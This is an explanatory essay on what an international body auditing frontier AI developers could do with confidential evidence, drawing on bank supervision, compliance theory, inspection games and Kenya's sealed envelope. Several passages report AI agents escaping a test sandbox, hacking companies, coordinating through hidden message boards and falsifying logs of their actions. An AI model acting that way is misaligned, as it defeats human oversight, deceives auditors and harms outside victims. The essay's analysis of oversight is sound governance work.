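# Confidential evidence and leverage in bodies that audit frontier AI developers

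## What an international auditing body would hold, and what exists today

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An auditing body is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, records and practices and reaches its own findings. Auditors see much that they may not publish, including trade secrets, unrepaired security flaws and the names of employees who spoke to them. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to investigate frontier developers. Governments and scientists have called for steps towards one, and whoever designs it will have to decide what it may do with evidence that the public cannot see.

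The calls grew louder after a series of accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that more than 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) were involved and that they coordinated through hidden message boards. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported incidents of their own. Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from the companies whose models caused them.

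### What an audit examines

Evaluators, who carry out these audits, test a model for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. They also check whether the company runs the safeguards it has announced. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, would have auditors examine the incentives inside the company as well, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

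The fullest official account of what an outsider can confirm is the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not speak for the UN itself. It lists four methods: audits by people, software that keeps audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a chip has done, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The scientists judge that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer uses and for what, roughly where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared safety tests. Current techniques do not let another party reliably verify a model's inner workings. An audit therefore relies heavily on records of what people and models did, and the auditing body would have to store those records.

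### The kinds of material, and who a leak would hurt

Access to the model itself is the most valuable thing a developer can give an auditor. Full access includes the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them to another machine has the model. A theft would hurt the company, which would lose its main asset, and the public, because the thief could remove the safeguards. Nobody can recall weights once they leave the provider's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes.

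An auditor can answer many questions without holding a copy of the confidential material. Under managed access, inspectors work within agreed limits that let them answer their question while unrelated secrets stay hidden. The UN board describes a technical version called confidential computing, in which the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test, both review the code, and each learns only the final result. The board doubts that this would withstand every state's capabilities.

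Some internal test results would harm the public more than the company if they leaked. A table of scores would at worst embarrass the company, but the full record of a hacking or biology test contains the prompts and the model's working answers, which a malicious person could use as a manual.

Training and computing records cover the chips, data and methods behind a model. Competitors and rival governments would both want them, so a leak can harm a state as well as a company. Even basic facts such as the location or capacity of a data centre can reveal strategic information, and the UN board treats this as a trade-off between transparency and security.

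Incident logs record step by step what a model did. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). Two of the victims learned of the break-in from Anthropic. A leak of such logs could expose victims whose security flaws have not been fixed, and it could cost the developer money in court. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

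Logs can also be wrong. The governance scholar Trager (2026) writes in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that OpenAI's escaped agents found a way to falsify records of their actions. An auditing body therefore needs custody of its evidence, meaning physical or digital control of it and a duty to keep it secret and unaltered. It also needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each item, when, and what they did to it.

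A leak of staff interviews or whistleblower reports first hurts the people who gave them. An employee who tells an inspector that managers skipped a test may lose their job or face a lawsuit. Such testimony can show who knew and who decided, which logs leave out. In September 2026, The New York Times reported, based on company emails it had seen, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster testing and that staff warnings about security went unheeded months before the Hugging Face breach.

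State intelligence is the material an international auditing body would be least able to gather itself. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence as something the US government has and no private company can replicate. An international body would have to get it from member states. A leak could reveal how a state collects its information, and that state would probably stop sharing it.

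### Confidential, sealed and hidden

All of this material is confidential, meaning the body may use it in its work but may not publish it or pass it on without permission or a legal ground. Sealed material is confidential material that stays closed until a stated event, decision or date, such as a court order or the third anniversary of the audit. Executives whose test results are sealed know the condition on which the results will come out, whereas those whose results are merely confidential can hope that they never will.

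A developer knows which logs it handed over, so it can correct any fault they show, prepare a defence or publish its own account first. It may not know that the body also has an email an employee copied or a message a state intercepted. The body cannot ask the developer to explain such material without revealing that it has it, and perhaps who supplied it. This makes the material awkward to use as a basis for corrections, and safer to use for deciding where inspectors should look.

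### An example: nine days without monitoring

A hypothetical case shows what an auditing body could do with its evidence. A developer promises in a published policy to use live monitoring whenever it runs an unreleased model that can break into computer systems inside the company. It then runs such a model for nine days with the monitoring off because it slows the work. Nothing visibly goes wrong. The auditing body holds the logs, and nobody else outside the company knows what happened.

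The details resemble recent events. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it planned to watch its most capable unreleased models more closely and aimed to alert safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the models in that breach had been running with some of their cyber restrictions off because OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes heightened concern about internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, where customers and regulators do not see it.

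The logs give the body leverage, which is the ability to change the developer's conduct because of what the body knows and could do with that knowledge. Leverage can work in three ways.

Compliance use means telling the developer about the finding privately to get the fault corrected. The body shows the logs to the safety team and the board, the company turns the monitoring back on and looks for damage done during the nine days, and inspectors return to check. The body may add conditional disclosure, a rule that keeps the finding private unless the developer fails to correct the fault by a deadline.

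Deterrent use comes earlier, discouraging a violation with the prospect that evidence of it will come out or that someone will act on that evidence. In the example, deterrence has already failed once, since the model ran. The logs may still discourage a second run, or a similar one at another company, if the people who decide know that the body keeps such records and believe it would use them.

In enforcement use, the body passes the logs to a regulator, prosecutor or court as evidence for a penalty, order or conviction. The nine-day run must have broken a law, and the logs must withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers. If the promise was purely voluntary, breaking it may not be an offence.

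The UN board's brief lists three functions for verification: detecting non-compliance, deterring it, and letting parties show that they comply. Detection can lead to a correction or a penalty, and the brief does not specify which.

### What exists in late 2026

The outsiders who see the most inside frontier developers are evaluators whom the companies invite and contract with. A few have access close to an employee's. The developer can often have information removed from the published report, a power called a redaction right. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the California legislators behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." One of the laws sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

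National institutes test models under agreements with developers. The United States has agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, but its early access to American models has depended on Washington, which blocked it for a time and lifted the block on 11 October 2026, two days before CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* appeared. An international body would also depend on Washington for early access to these models.

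A June 2026 US executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Fortune (2026) reported that the White House has no plans to publish the framework and will share it only with companies that may take part. The public therefore cannot read its rules for handling developers' secrets.

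In the same month, a government acted on evidence that others could not examine. Concerned about a reported way around the safeguards, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update noted that this raised questions about the evidence and how anyone could review it.

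The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* compares to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It assesses evidence but has no power to investigate companies. The UN panel called the Hugging Face breach "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control over AI.

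On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on the model, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. In the terms above, the accord provides for compliance use, and the company's own directors fill a role that an outside body might otherwise have.

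Two weeks later about 400 scientists, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want developers to keep models with hacking ability disconnected from the internet by default, and they ask for an international body to standardise best practice for aligning and containing models that do need outside connections. The body would also record and track containment failures. Organisations would have to report such security incidents to it, and the reports would "eventually" become public.

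The recommendations would not give the body power to enter a company, demand its logs or punish it, so it would hold only what developers send. In the nine-day example, where nothing escaped, it might receive nothing. Its reports would resemble sealed material, except that the letter sets no date or event for opening them. The proposal also lacks full support. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risk from rogue systems.

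Other proposals also stop short of inspection or leave it open. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed independent assessments whose non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Trager's standards organisation would judge whether states regulate their developers properly, and would need no international inspectors inside companies, according to a Bulgarian summary of the essay, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. It could therefore work while holding few company secrets.

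### Where the views part

A body with real access to developers would have to choose what to do with the nine days of logs, and there are four views on how to use such evidence. The first is that the body should take the logs to the developer in private and press for a repair, on the theory that companies show more to inspectors who keep quiet. The second is that the evidence is most valuable while it stays sealed, as a deterrent against trying the same thing again. The third is that secret evidence is useful only when it can lead to a penalty, an order or a conviction. The fourth is that the body should publish everything except what would be dangerous to release, because findings the public never sees change too little.

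These views differ on five points. The case for quiet correction depends on whether private pressure changes what developers do. Prosecution depends on who can compel a company, or the state that hosts it, to hand over material. Control over publication matters to every view, because a developer with a broad right to redact can remove the substance of a public report and leave a threat of release with little force. The fourth point is whether the body can keep its material secret and intact despite interest from spies and company lawyers. The fifth is who works for the body and who pays them.

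## The case for confidential findings that lead to corrections

People who would show the nine days of logs only to the developer care more about getting the monitoring turned back on than about blame, and they rely on secrecy to keep the company talking.

Bank supervisors make the same argument. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, keeps its examination reports secret. In a proposal to revise its secrecy rules, the OCC (2026) warned that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors or even start a run. Banks that feared this would tell examiners less. Examiners would also hold back criticism that a bank needs to hear, for fear of its effect once public.

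An AI developer has no depositors who might panic, but it still has legal reasons to be guarded with inspectors. A company that faces a lawsuit, as OpenAI does over the Hugging Face breach, will weigh every answer it gives them. If the answers stay private, an engineer might volunteer that the monitoring had also failed on earlier runs, which inspectors could not learn from nine days of logs. It is hard to say how much confidentiality increases candour. The OCC relies on its experience as a supervisor and offers no measurement, and in the same proposal it concedes that its current rules put too much weight on confidentiality and make the agency harder to hold to account.

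The case also assumes that failures often come from vague policies or inadequate tools. The policy may have been so vague that the team thought reviewing logs each evening counted as "live" monitoring. The monitoring software may have been too slow for the new model, with nobody free to fix it. A fine would fix neither problem, whereas a private letter that led the company to rewrite the policy and repair the software would make the next run safer.

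### How a bank examination works

US bank supervision shows how private correction works in practice. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), a handbook for examiners, assigns staff to work full time at the largest banks under an examiner-in-charge. The agency replaces that examiner periodically to keep the role objective. The law requires a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and examiners update their assessment each quarter. A resident examiner at an AI developer might notice within a day or two that nobody was monitoring a model, while an annual auditor would find the gap months later, if at all.

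When examiners find a serious fault, they write to the bank's board and management. OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the manual for these letters, limits each finding to one concern and sets out what it must contain. For the nine-day run, the examiner would describe the missing monitoring, identify the cause (the software slowed the work, and anyone on the team could switch it off), and explain what could happen if the practice continued. The finding would then state what the company must achieve, such as no further runs without monitoring, and record who has promised to do it and by when. Examiners leave the method to the bank, but they may not write "we recommend", because that would make the correction sound optional.

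Such a finding requires either a practice that departs from prudent standards and has caused or threatens material financial harm, or a substantive violation of banking law. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) told examiners to put these matters ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. If an AI auditing body copied that standard literally, the nine-day run might not qualify, because the company broke its own policy but lost no money. The examiner could send only an informal observation, which requires no correction and which examiners may not follow up. The body would have to replace financial harm with harm to security or safety. The run would then probably qualify, because the test covers practices that could reasonably be expected to cause harm if they continued.

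If the bank's managers cannot say during the examination how they will fix the problem, they have 30 days from receiving the letter to commit to a plan and name the people responsible. Examiners normally check progress every quarter. Once the bank has acted, they test the fix and close the finding if it works. If the fix fails or the bank misses the deadline, they mark the finding "past due".

This timetable is slow for an AI developer, because the 30 days allowed for a reply are more than three times the length of the nine-day run. The developer also cannot make up for the missed monitoring, since nobody can go back and watch the model live. Under the OCC manual, examiners tell a bank when a violation cannot be corrected. The developer can still change its practice and search its records for other unmonitored runs. Bank examiners can order a similar search, called a lookback, but only in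 limited circumstances, such as a suspected pattern of violations or widespread errors in a bank's records.

The OCC's procedure for confirming repairs would transfer badly to AI developers. When a bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and have checked a repair themselves, OCC examiners must rely substantially on their work. Because AI agents can falsify logs, as OpenAI's did, a developer's internal auditors could check in good faith and still be misled. OCC examiners are also not allowed to keep a finding open to see whether the repair lasts. Under the same rule, if a developer satisfied its examiners in March and dropped the monitoring again in May, the examiners would have to issue a new finding, marked as a repeat.

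Examiners also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5, which combines scores for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A developer's rating might include a score for monitoring, and directors who saw the rating worsen from 2 to 3 would know that the nine days had counted against them. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) allows the agency to consider a higher capital requirement for a bank whose overall rating is 4 or worse.

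If a bank does not correct a fault in time, the OCC can move to a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that it does not normally publish. The next step is a cease-and-desist order, which is generally public and enforceable in federal court. Violating the order can result in fines, and a wilful violation is grounds for receivership, in which the government takes control of the bank. The agency's policy is to intervene no more than it reasonably must, but it can skip steps. For a substantive violation of law, it would generally not use the private agreement and could go straight to a public order.

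If the same steps applied to the developer, a missed deadline would lead to a private agreement with stricter terms, and another unmonitored run would lead to a public order. The equivalent of receivership might be a ban on running the model at all. The OCC also has a procedure for serious or repeated information security faults that are unlikely to cause financial harm, and these faults are probably the closest match to missing monitoring. It sends the bank a notice demanding a plan to correct the faults, and it can impose an order if the bank does not produce the plan or follow it.

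The supervisor owns the confidential information throughout. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, and under its *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (eCFR, 2020), examination reports and letters remain "the property of the Board", even in the bank's own files. The bank generally needs written permission to show them to outsiders, and a litigant who wants them must show a substantial need that outweighs the need for secrecy. The bank owns documents it wrote for its own business, provided they do not reveal what the examiners said.

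Under the same rule, the developer could publish its own logs of the nine days but could not quote a flattering line from the examiner's letter. AI evaluators are usually in the opposite position, since the developer can often redact their reports. The rule also means the public may never learn that a letter exists.

US agencies now want to relax these restrictions. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes proposals to let banks share such material with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without asking permission each time. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the OCC would also release certain records on request once they are 25 years old. Those records would stay confidential until a known date, but by then few of the executives they describe would still be in their jobs.

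### Persuasion first, punishment in reserve

A theory from the study of treaties supports the belief that most faults are honest ones. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their agreements. Reconsidering every day whether to follow a rule takes too much effort, so bureaucracies tend to follow the rule they have. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and their officials feel bound by what they have signed. An official who proposes open violation therefore has to win over colleagues who assume the rule applies. They admit that nobody can prove this tendency statistically, but adopt it as a working assumption because it directs attention to what usually improves compliance, whereas sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

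Political scientists call this the managerial school, because it treats a breach as a problem to manage. The school attributes most breaches to ambiguous treaties, states' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control, according to its critics Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* The school's remedies are better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. For the developer, that would mean a clearer definition of live monitoring, help with building software that keeps up with the model, and regular reports to the auditing body.

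The theory fits a company's promise less well than it fits a treaty. States bargain over a treaty for years, and each expects the others to keep it. A developer usually writes its published safety policy alone and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave punishment a larger place in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They picture a regulator's tools as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base and settles most cases. Warnings come next, then civil and criminal penalties, and loss of the licence to operate is at the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up when a company does not cooperate, and moves back down when it does. Punishing first would antagonise companies that meant to comply, while relying only on persuasion would let cynical companies exploit the regulator. The possibility of losing their licence gives companies a reason to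 respond to persuasion, even if the regulator almost never revokes one.

The OCC's procedure follows this pyramid, which makes a better case for private letters than the managerial theory does. The examiner doesn't need to know in advance whether a developer was careless or cynical, because the developer's response to the first letter is some evidence of which it was. But the pyramid only works if severe sanctions are available when milder steps fail.

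### When a promise is expensive to keep

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that punishment is rare, but they doubt this shows that punishment is unnecessary. They point out that a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may be signing those that require little of them. The important measure is a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

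A model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs shows why depth matters. Each gains if both keep the agreement, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complied. If one cheats, both return to high tariffs for n periods as punishment. In the usual notation for such games, the agreement holds when

T − C ≤ (d + d² + … + dⁿ)(C − N)

Here C is what a country gets per period when both comply, T is what it gets in the period when it cheats, and N is what it gets per period during the punishment. The discount factor d, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95, makes future losses count for slightly less than present ones. The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the total loss from the punishment. That total is about 1.85 times the loss per period if the punishment lasts two periods, and 19 times if it is permanent.

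As the agreed tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. If tariffs start at 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to support a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

History gives this argument some support. When world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. Signatories violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, an unusually ambitious arms agreement, in ways that are hard to blame on confusion. For example, one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well, because they made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how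 many weapons it would have kept without the treaties.

Monitoring a model for nine days is a shallow commitment that requires some computing power and perhaps a few days' delay, and a private letter may well be enough to secure it. Holding back a finished model for six months while competitors release theirs is a deep commitment. A developer's good record on shallow commitments is weak evidence that it would keep deep ones, particularly when the company chose its own commitments.

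The two sides disagree about whether a developer gains by breaking the rule. Developers that want their models monitored but sometimes fail to do it need help and clear instructions. But if each developer would rather skip the monitoring while its rivals do it, the penalty has to outweigh the time saved. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if such conflicts of interest are much rarer than game theorists assume, and that motives are hard to observe.

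In the example, the team switched the monitoring off because it slowed the work, which fits either account. An examiner would want to know whether executives approved the decision, whether similar gaps tend to occur just before product launches, and whether the company reported the lapse before anyone asked. The unheeded staff warnings at OpenAI suggest that a company can put speed first even when people inside it understand the risk. Developers are racing each other, so it would be unwise to design an auditing body that assumes their lapses are innocent.

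### What stands behind the letter

A bank cannot refuse an examination by the OCC. The law gives the agency access to the bank's records, and if those are not enough, it can open a formal investigation, issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Witnesses who lie may face criminal penalties. The OCC's private letter to a bank is courteous, but both sides know when they discuss the deadline that the agency can fine the bank or take it over.

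An evaluator invited by a developer can write the same letter. Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to resident bank examiners. But if the developer ignores the deadline, the evaluator can't impose a private agreement or seek an order. It can complain to the board, publish whatever its contract allows, or leave. If it leaves, it loses its access, and the developer can look for a more agreeable replacement.

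Confidentiality also matters more to an invited evaluator than to a bank examiner. A bank must produce its records whether or not it trusts the examiner, so confidentiality gains the examiner only the extra information that staff volunteer. An invited evaluator depends on goodwill for almost everything it sees. It also has fewer options than a bank examiner when private persuasion fails.

An international body might not have to punish anyone itself. Downs and colleagues suspect that enforcement often works best when decentralised, for example through individual states' trade measures or domestic law. The body could send the private letter and leave the harsher steps to member governments. The developer would then have to believe that its host government would act on the finding, even against a company that government wants to succeed.

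## The case for sealed evidence as a deterrent

An auditing body that cannot fine anyone can still hold material that a developer wants kept secret. On this view, the body should keep the nine days of logs sealed and tell the developer what would cause it to release them, rather than publish them or take them straight to a prosecutor.

The body can release the logs only once. After that, the developer has already suffered the embarrassment and the lawsuits, so the logs no longer deter it. While they stay sealed, the body can threaten to release them if the developer switches the monitoring off again. That threat would give the developer a reason to heed a private letter, even from a body with no legal powers.

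### How large the threat has to be

A developer tempted to break a rule compares what it would gain with what it expects to lose. The threat deters the violation when

p × r × L > g

Here p is the chance that the body detects the violation, and r is the chance that it then releases the evidence or that someone acts on it. L is the developer's resulting loss, and g is its gain from the violation. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of each, so r is low if the body intends to release its evidence but has convinced nobody that it will.

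*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar condition for companies that handle personal data. They comply if complying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and other losses. The condition has no r because it assumes that a regulator will punish a violator it has caught, which a body with a sealed file can't assume.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would earn $200 million by skipping the monitoring and getting a product out sooner. The body has an even chance of noticing (p = 0.5), and release of the evidence would cost the developer $2 billion (L) in lawsuits and lost contracts. Then p × L is $1 billion, so the threat deters only if r, the chance of release that executives expect once the body has noticed, exceeds 0.2. If they put r at 0.1, they expect to lose $100 million and go ahead. Better detection alone would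 not deter them, because even certain detection would raise the expected loss only to $200 million, which equals the gain.

An even chance of detection may be too high an estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an audit in which inspectors check 8 of a company's 20 controls and notice a fault in a checked control 80 percent of the time. They have a 32 percent chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about 69 percent over three annual audits. In the example, r would have to exceed 0.31 with one audit and 0.15 with three. But the three-audit figure assumes that the fault lasts for years, and the nine-day run would end long before a second audit. Automatic logging would raise p more than repeat audits would for such a short violation.

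Secrecy affects p and r in opposite directions. Staff may tell more to inspectors who keep quiet, which raises p. But if outsiders do not know what the body holds, they cannot press it to act, which lowers r. With the gain still at $200 million and the loss at $2 billion, the effect might look like this:

| Illustrative policy | p | r | Expected loss | Deters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body normally publishes, staff are guarded | 0.4 | 0.8 | $640 million | Yes |
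| Body seals files under a firm release rule, staff talk freely | 0.7 | 0.8 | $1,120 million | Yes |
| Body seals files and releases them at its discretion, staff talk freely | 0.7 | 0.1 | $140 million | No |

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers. In this example, more candour raises the expected loss by three quarters, but that doesn't make up for the fall in r, which cuts the loss to an eighth, so sealing works only if r stays high.

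A sealed file can also raise L. If a second violation would lead to the release of the evidence from both runs, and the combined loss were $3 billion, r would need to exceed only 0.13.

### Why the developer may not believe the threat

Suppose the developer switches the monitoring off a second time. Releasing the logs would not undo the second run, and it might end the body's access if the company can turn inspectors away or its host government can withdraw from the arrangement. The body therefore has to weigh one release against all its future inspections, and waiting another month will usually look better. The developer can predict this, so r falls, perhaps close to zero, even though no one at the body has decided to be lenient.

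In game theory, inspection games model an inspector with limited resources and a party that gains by breaking a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) follows earlier work in assuming that a caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the inspection regime has failed. The inspector likes full compliance best and an undetected violation least. Similarly, an auditing body that releases its sealed evidence reveals that its supervision did not prevent the violation, which gives it a second reason to keep the evidence sealed.

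Harsher penalties may do little to improve compliance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the paradox of penalties, in which a larger penalty leads the auditor to check less often in equilibrium, because fewer checks are enough to make cheating unattractive. How often the audited party complies depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments that the paper reviews, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. The penalty L therefore matters with real people, but a designer should first consider what the body itself loses by releasing a file and what it loses by withholding one.

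The inspector does better if it can commit in advance. Suppose a developer could break a rule in one of two quarters and the inspector can make only one visit. A visit in the right quarter always catches the violation, the penalty equals the gain from cheating, and the inspector considers a caught violation half as bad as a missed one. By von Stengel's formulas, if neither side can commit, the inspector visits in the first quarter with probability one third and the developer cheats in that quarter with probability two thirds. If the inspector instead announces the same one-third probability and lets a verifiable random device decide, the developer complies in the first quarter and the inspector's expected loss falls by half.

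This arrangement is weak once the inspector has used its visit, because the developer is then certain to cheat in the second quarter. A body that has released its only file is in a similar position, so it has to keep collecting evidence.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider this kind of announced commitment a natural fit for inspection, where anyone can watch a random device choose the date of a visit. It is harder to apply to the release of evidence, because nobody can verify a promise to publish until the body has to keep it.

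### Kenya's sealed envelope

One commission of inquiry tried to use a sealed list as leverage over a government. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, two months of violence killed more than 1,000 people and drove about 500,000 from their homes. The commission, chaired by the Kenyan judge Philip Waki, listed people it thought investigators should pursue and sealed the names in an envelope. As Oyieke explains in *Public hearings and secret envelopes*, Kenya had to create a special tribunal by a deadline, or the names would go to the International Criminal Court (ICC). Kenyan governments had ignored earlier commissions, so this one left the envelope with an African Union panel under Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general who had mediated the peace.

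The threat led the two leaders of the coalition government to sign an agreement to create the tribunal just before the deadline in December 2008. Parliament rejected the necessary bill in February 2009, further attempts failed, and the government received several extensions. Dutton and Alleblas (2017) interviewed Kenyans about the court's influence and report that several had seen the court as an empty threat at this stage. Some recalled William Ruto, a minister whom it later charged, saying that the court would take 90 years to do anything.

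Keeping the names secret may have weakened the pressure. Dutton and Alleblas cite an argument that many legislators thought they were too unimportant for the ICC to pursue, because it could try only a handful of people, while a Kenyan tribunal could have tried hundreds. Some may have hoped that the court would remove their rivals. Executives who know only that an auditing body has a file on somebody in their industry could reason the same way.

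Annan handed over the envelope in July 2009. The African Union Panel of Eminent African Personalities (2009) said it had made the decision in light of an agreement between Kenyan ministers and the prosecutor. But according to VOA, members of the Kenyan delegation had said they had until at least September, and possibly until July 2010. The ICC (2009) announced that Kenya had promised to refer the matter to the court within a year if national proceedings failed. The deadline had looked fixed but had become a matter of judgement, and the parties disagreed about when it fell.

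The handover also left open what would happen to the people on the list. The prosecutor opened the envelope, resealed it and put it in a vault. A second notice from the ICC (2009) quotes him reserving the right to investigate "those individuals or others, or none". Oyieke notes that nobody has established whether the six people the prosecutor eventually pursued were the ones the commission had listed.

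The prosecutor named the six in December 2010, and people whom Dutton and Alleblas interviewed called it a "game changer". A judge warned the suspects against hate speech, politicians chose their words more carefully, and the 2013 election was relatively peaceful. Dutton and Alleblas give the court part of the credit, but they also note that two suspects who had led opposing sides, Ruto and Uhuru Kenyatta, allied against the court, which eased tensions between their ethnic groups. By then the pressure came from a public prosecution, so the relatively peaceful election is poor evidence that sealed lists deter violence.

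The prosecution also provoked resistance. Kenyatta and Ruto won the election, parliament voted twice to leave the court, and prosecution witnesses reported bribes and threats. The suspects denied any part in the bribes and threats, and the cases collapsed. While it stayed sealed, the envelope changed the government's conduct much less than its supporters had hoped, largely because the government thought it could keep postponing the consequences.

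### Making release hard to avoid

A deadline that nobody can extend is the most direct remedy. The US audit regulator gives accounting firms twelve months to repair faults in their quality controls. For the nine-day run, a published rule might give the developer 90 days to restore the monitoring and require the body to release an edited version of the logs if the developer failed. Nobody at the body would then have to decide whether to confront the developer. Somebody would still have to certify that the developer had met the condition. The condition should therefore be something inspectors can check, such as working monitoring on every run, rather than an agreement to act, which Kenya's leaders found easy to sign.

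But a rule that spares everyone who repairs the fault would get the fault fixed without deterring anyone. The developer could run its model unmonitored, keep the $200 million and switch the monitoring back on when the letter arrives. Since the file would stay sealed, r for a first violation would be close to zero.

To deter the first run, the body would have to release something even after a repair, perhaps on a fixed date three years later. If each year's delay reduces the loss by 5 percent, a $2 billion loss falls to about $1.7 billion, and the required r rises only from 0.2 to 0.23. A certain release in three years therefore deters far better than a doubtful one next month. The developer would have less reason to cooperate with the repair, though the body could offer a shorter, less detailed release if the repair is prompt.

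Another remedy is to have a separate panel, rather than the inspectors, decide whether to release a file. A panel with no inspections of its own to protect loses less by releasing it, so this changes the decision-maker's payoffs, as recommended in the theory. Annan's panel had no prisons or factories to inspect, and it handed over the envelope despite the dispute about timing.

The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, the CPT, inspects places of detention and normally publishes its reports only with the state's agreement. If a state will not cooperate or refuses to improve conditions, the committee itself can decide to issue a public statement, after hearing the state and by a two-thirds vote. Its *Public statements* page lists eleven between 1992 and July 2024. The CPT describes the power as a last resort, and a government that reads this record can reasonably conclude that r is low.

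Even so, the committee's dealings with Russia suggest that release need not end access at once. According to the CPT's *News 2025* (2025), it made 30 visits there between 1998 and 2021, and Russia let it publish four of the reports. The committee issued four public statements on Russia between 2001 and 2019 and still gained access afterwards. It issued a fifth in November 2024, and the CPT (2026) records that Russia gave notice in October 2025 of its withdrawal, which took effect a year later. The fifth statement may not have contributed to the withdrawal, since the Council of Europe had already expelled Russia in March 2022. The CPT's *Council of Europe anti-torture Committee issues a public statement* (2024) explains that the convention continued to bind Russia after the expulsion. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's invitation has no such protection and should expect to lose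 access sooner.

A release panel can also become too timid to publish. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions work by Rahman showing that occasional tests with deliberately induced violations can keep a monitor honest. Reviewers could give the panel an invented file that meets every condition for publication, see how the panel votes, and stop the process before anything is published.

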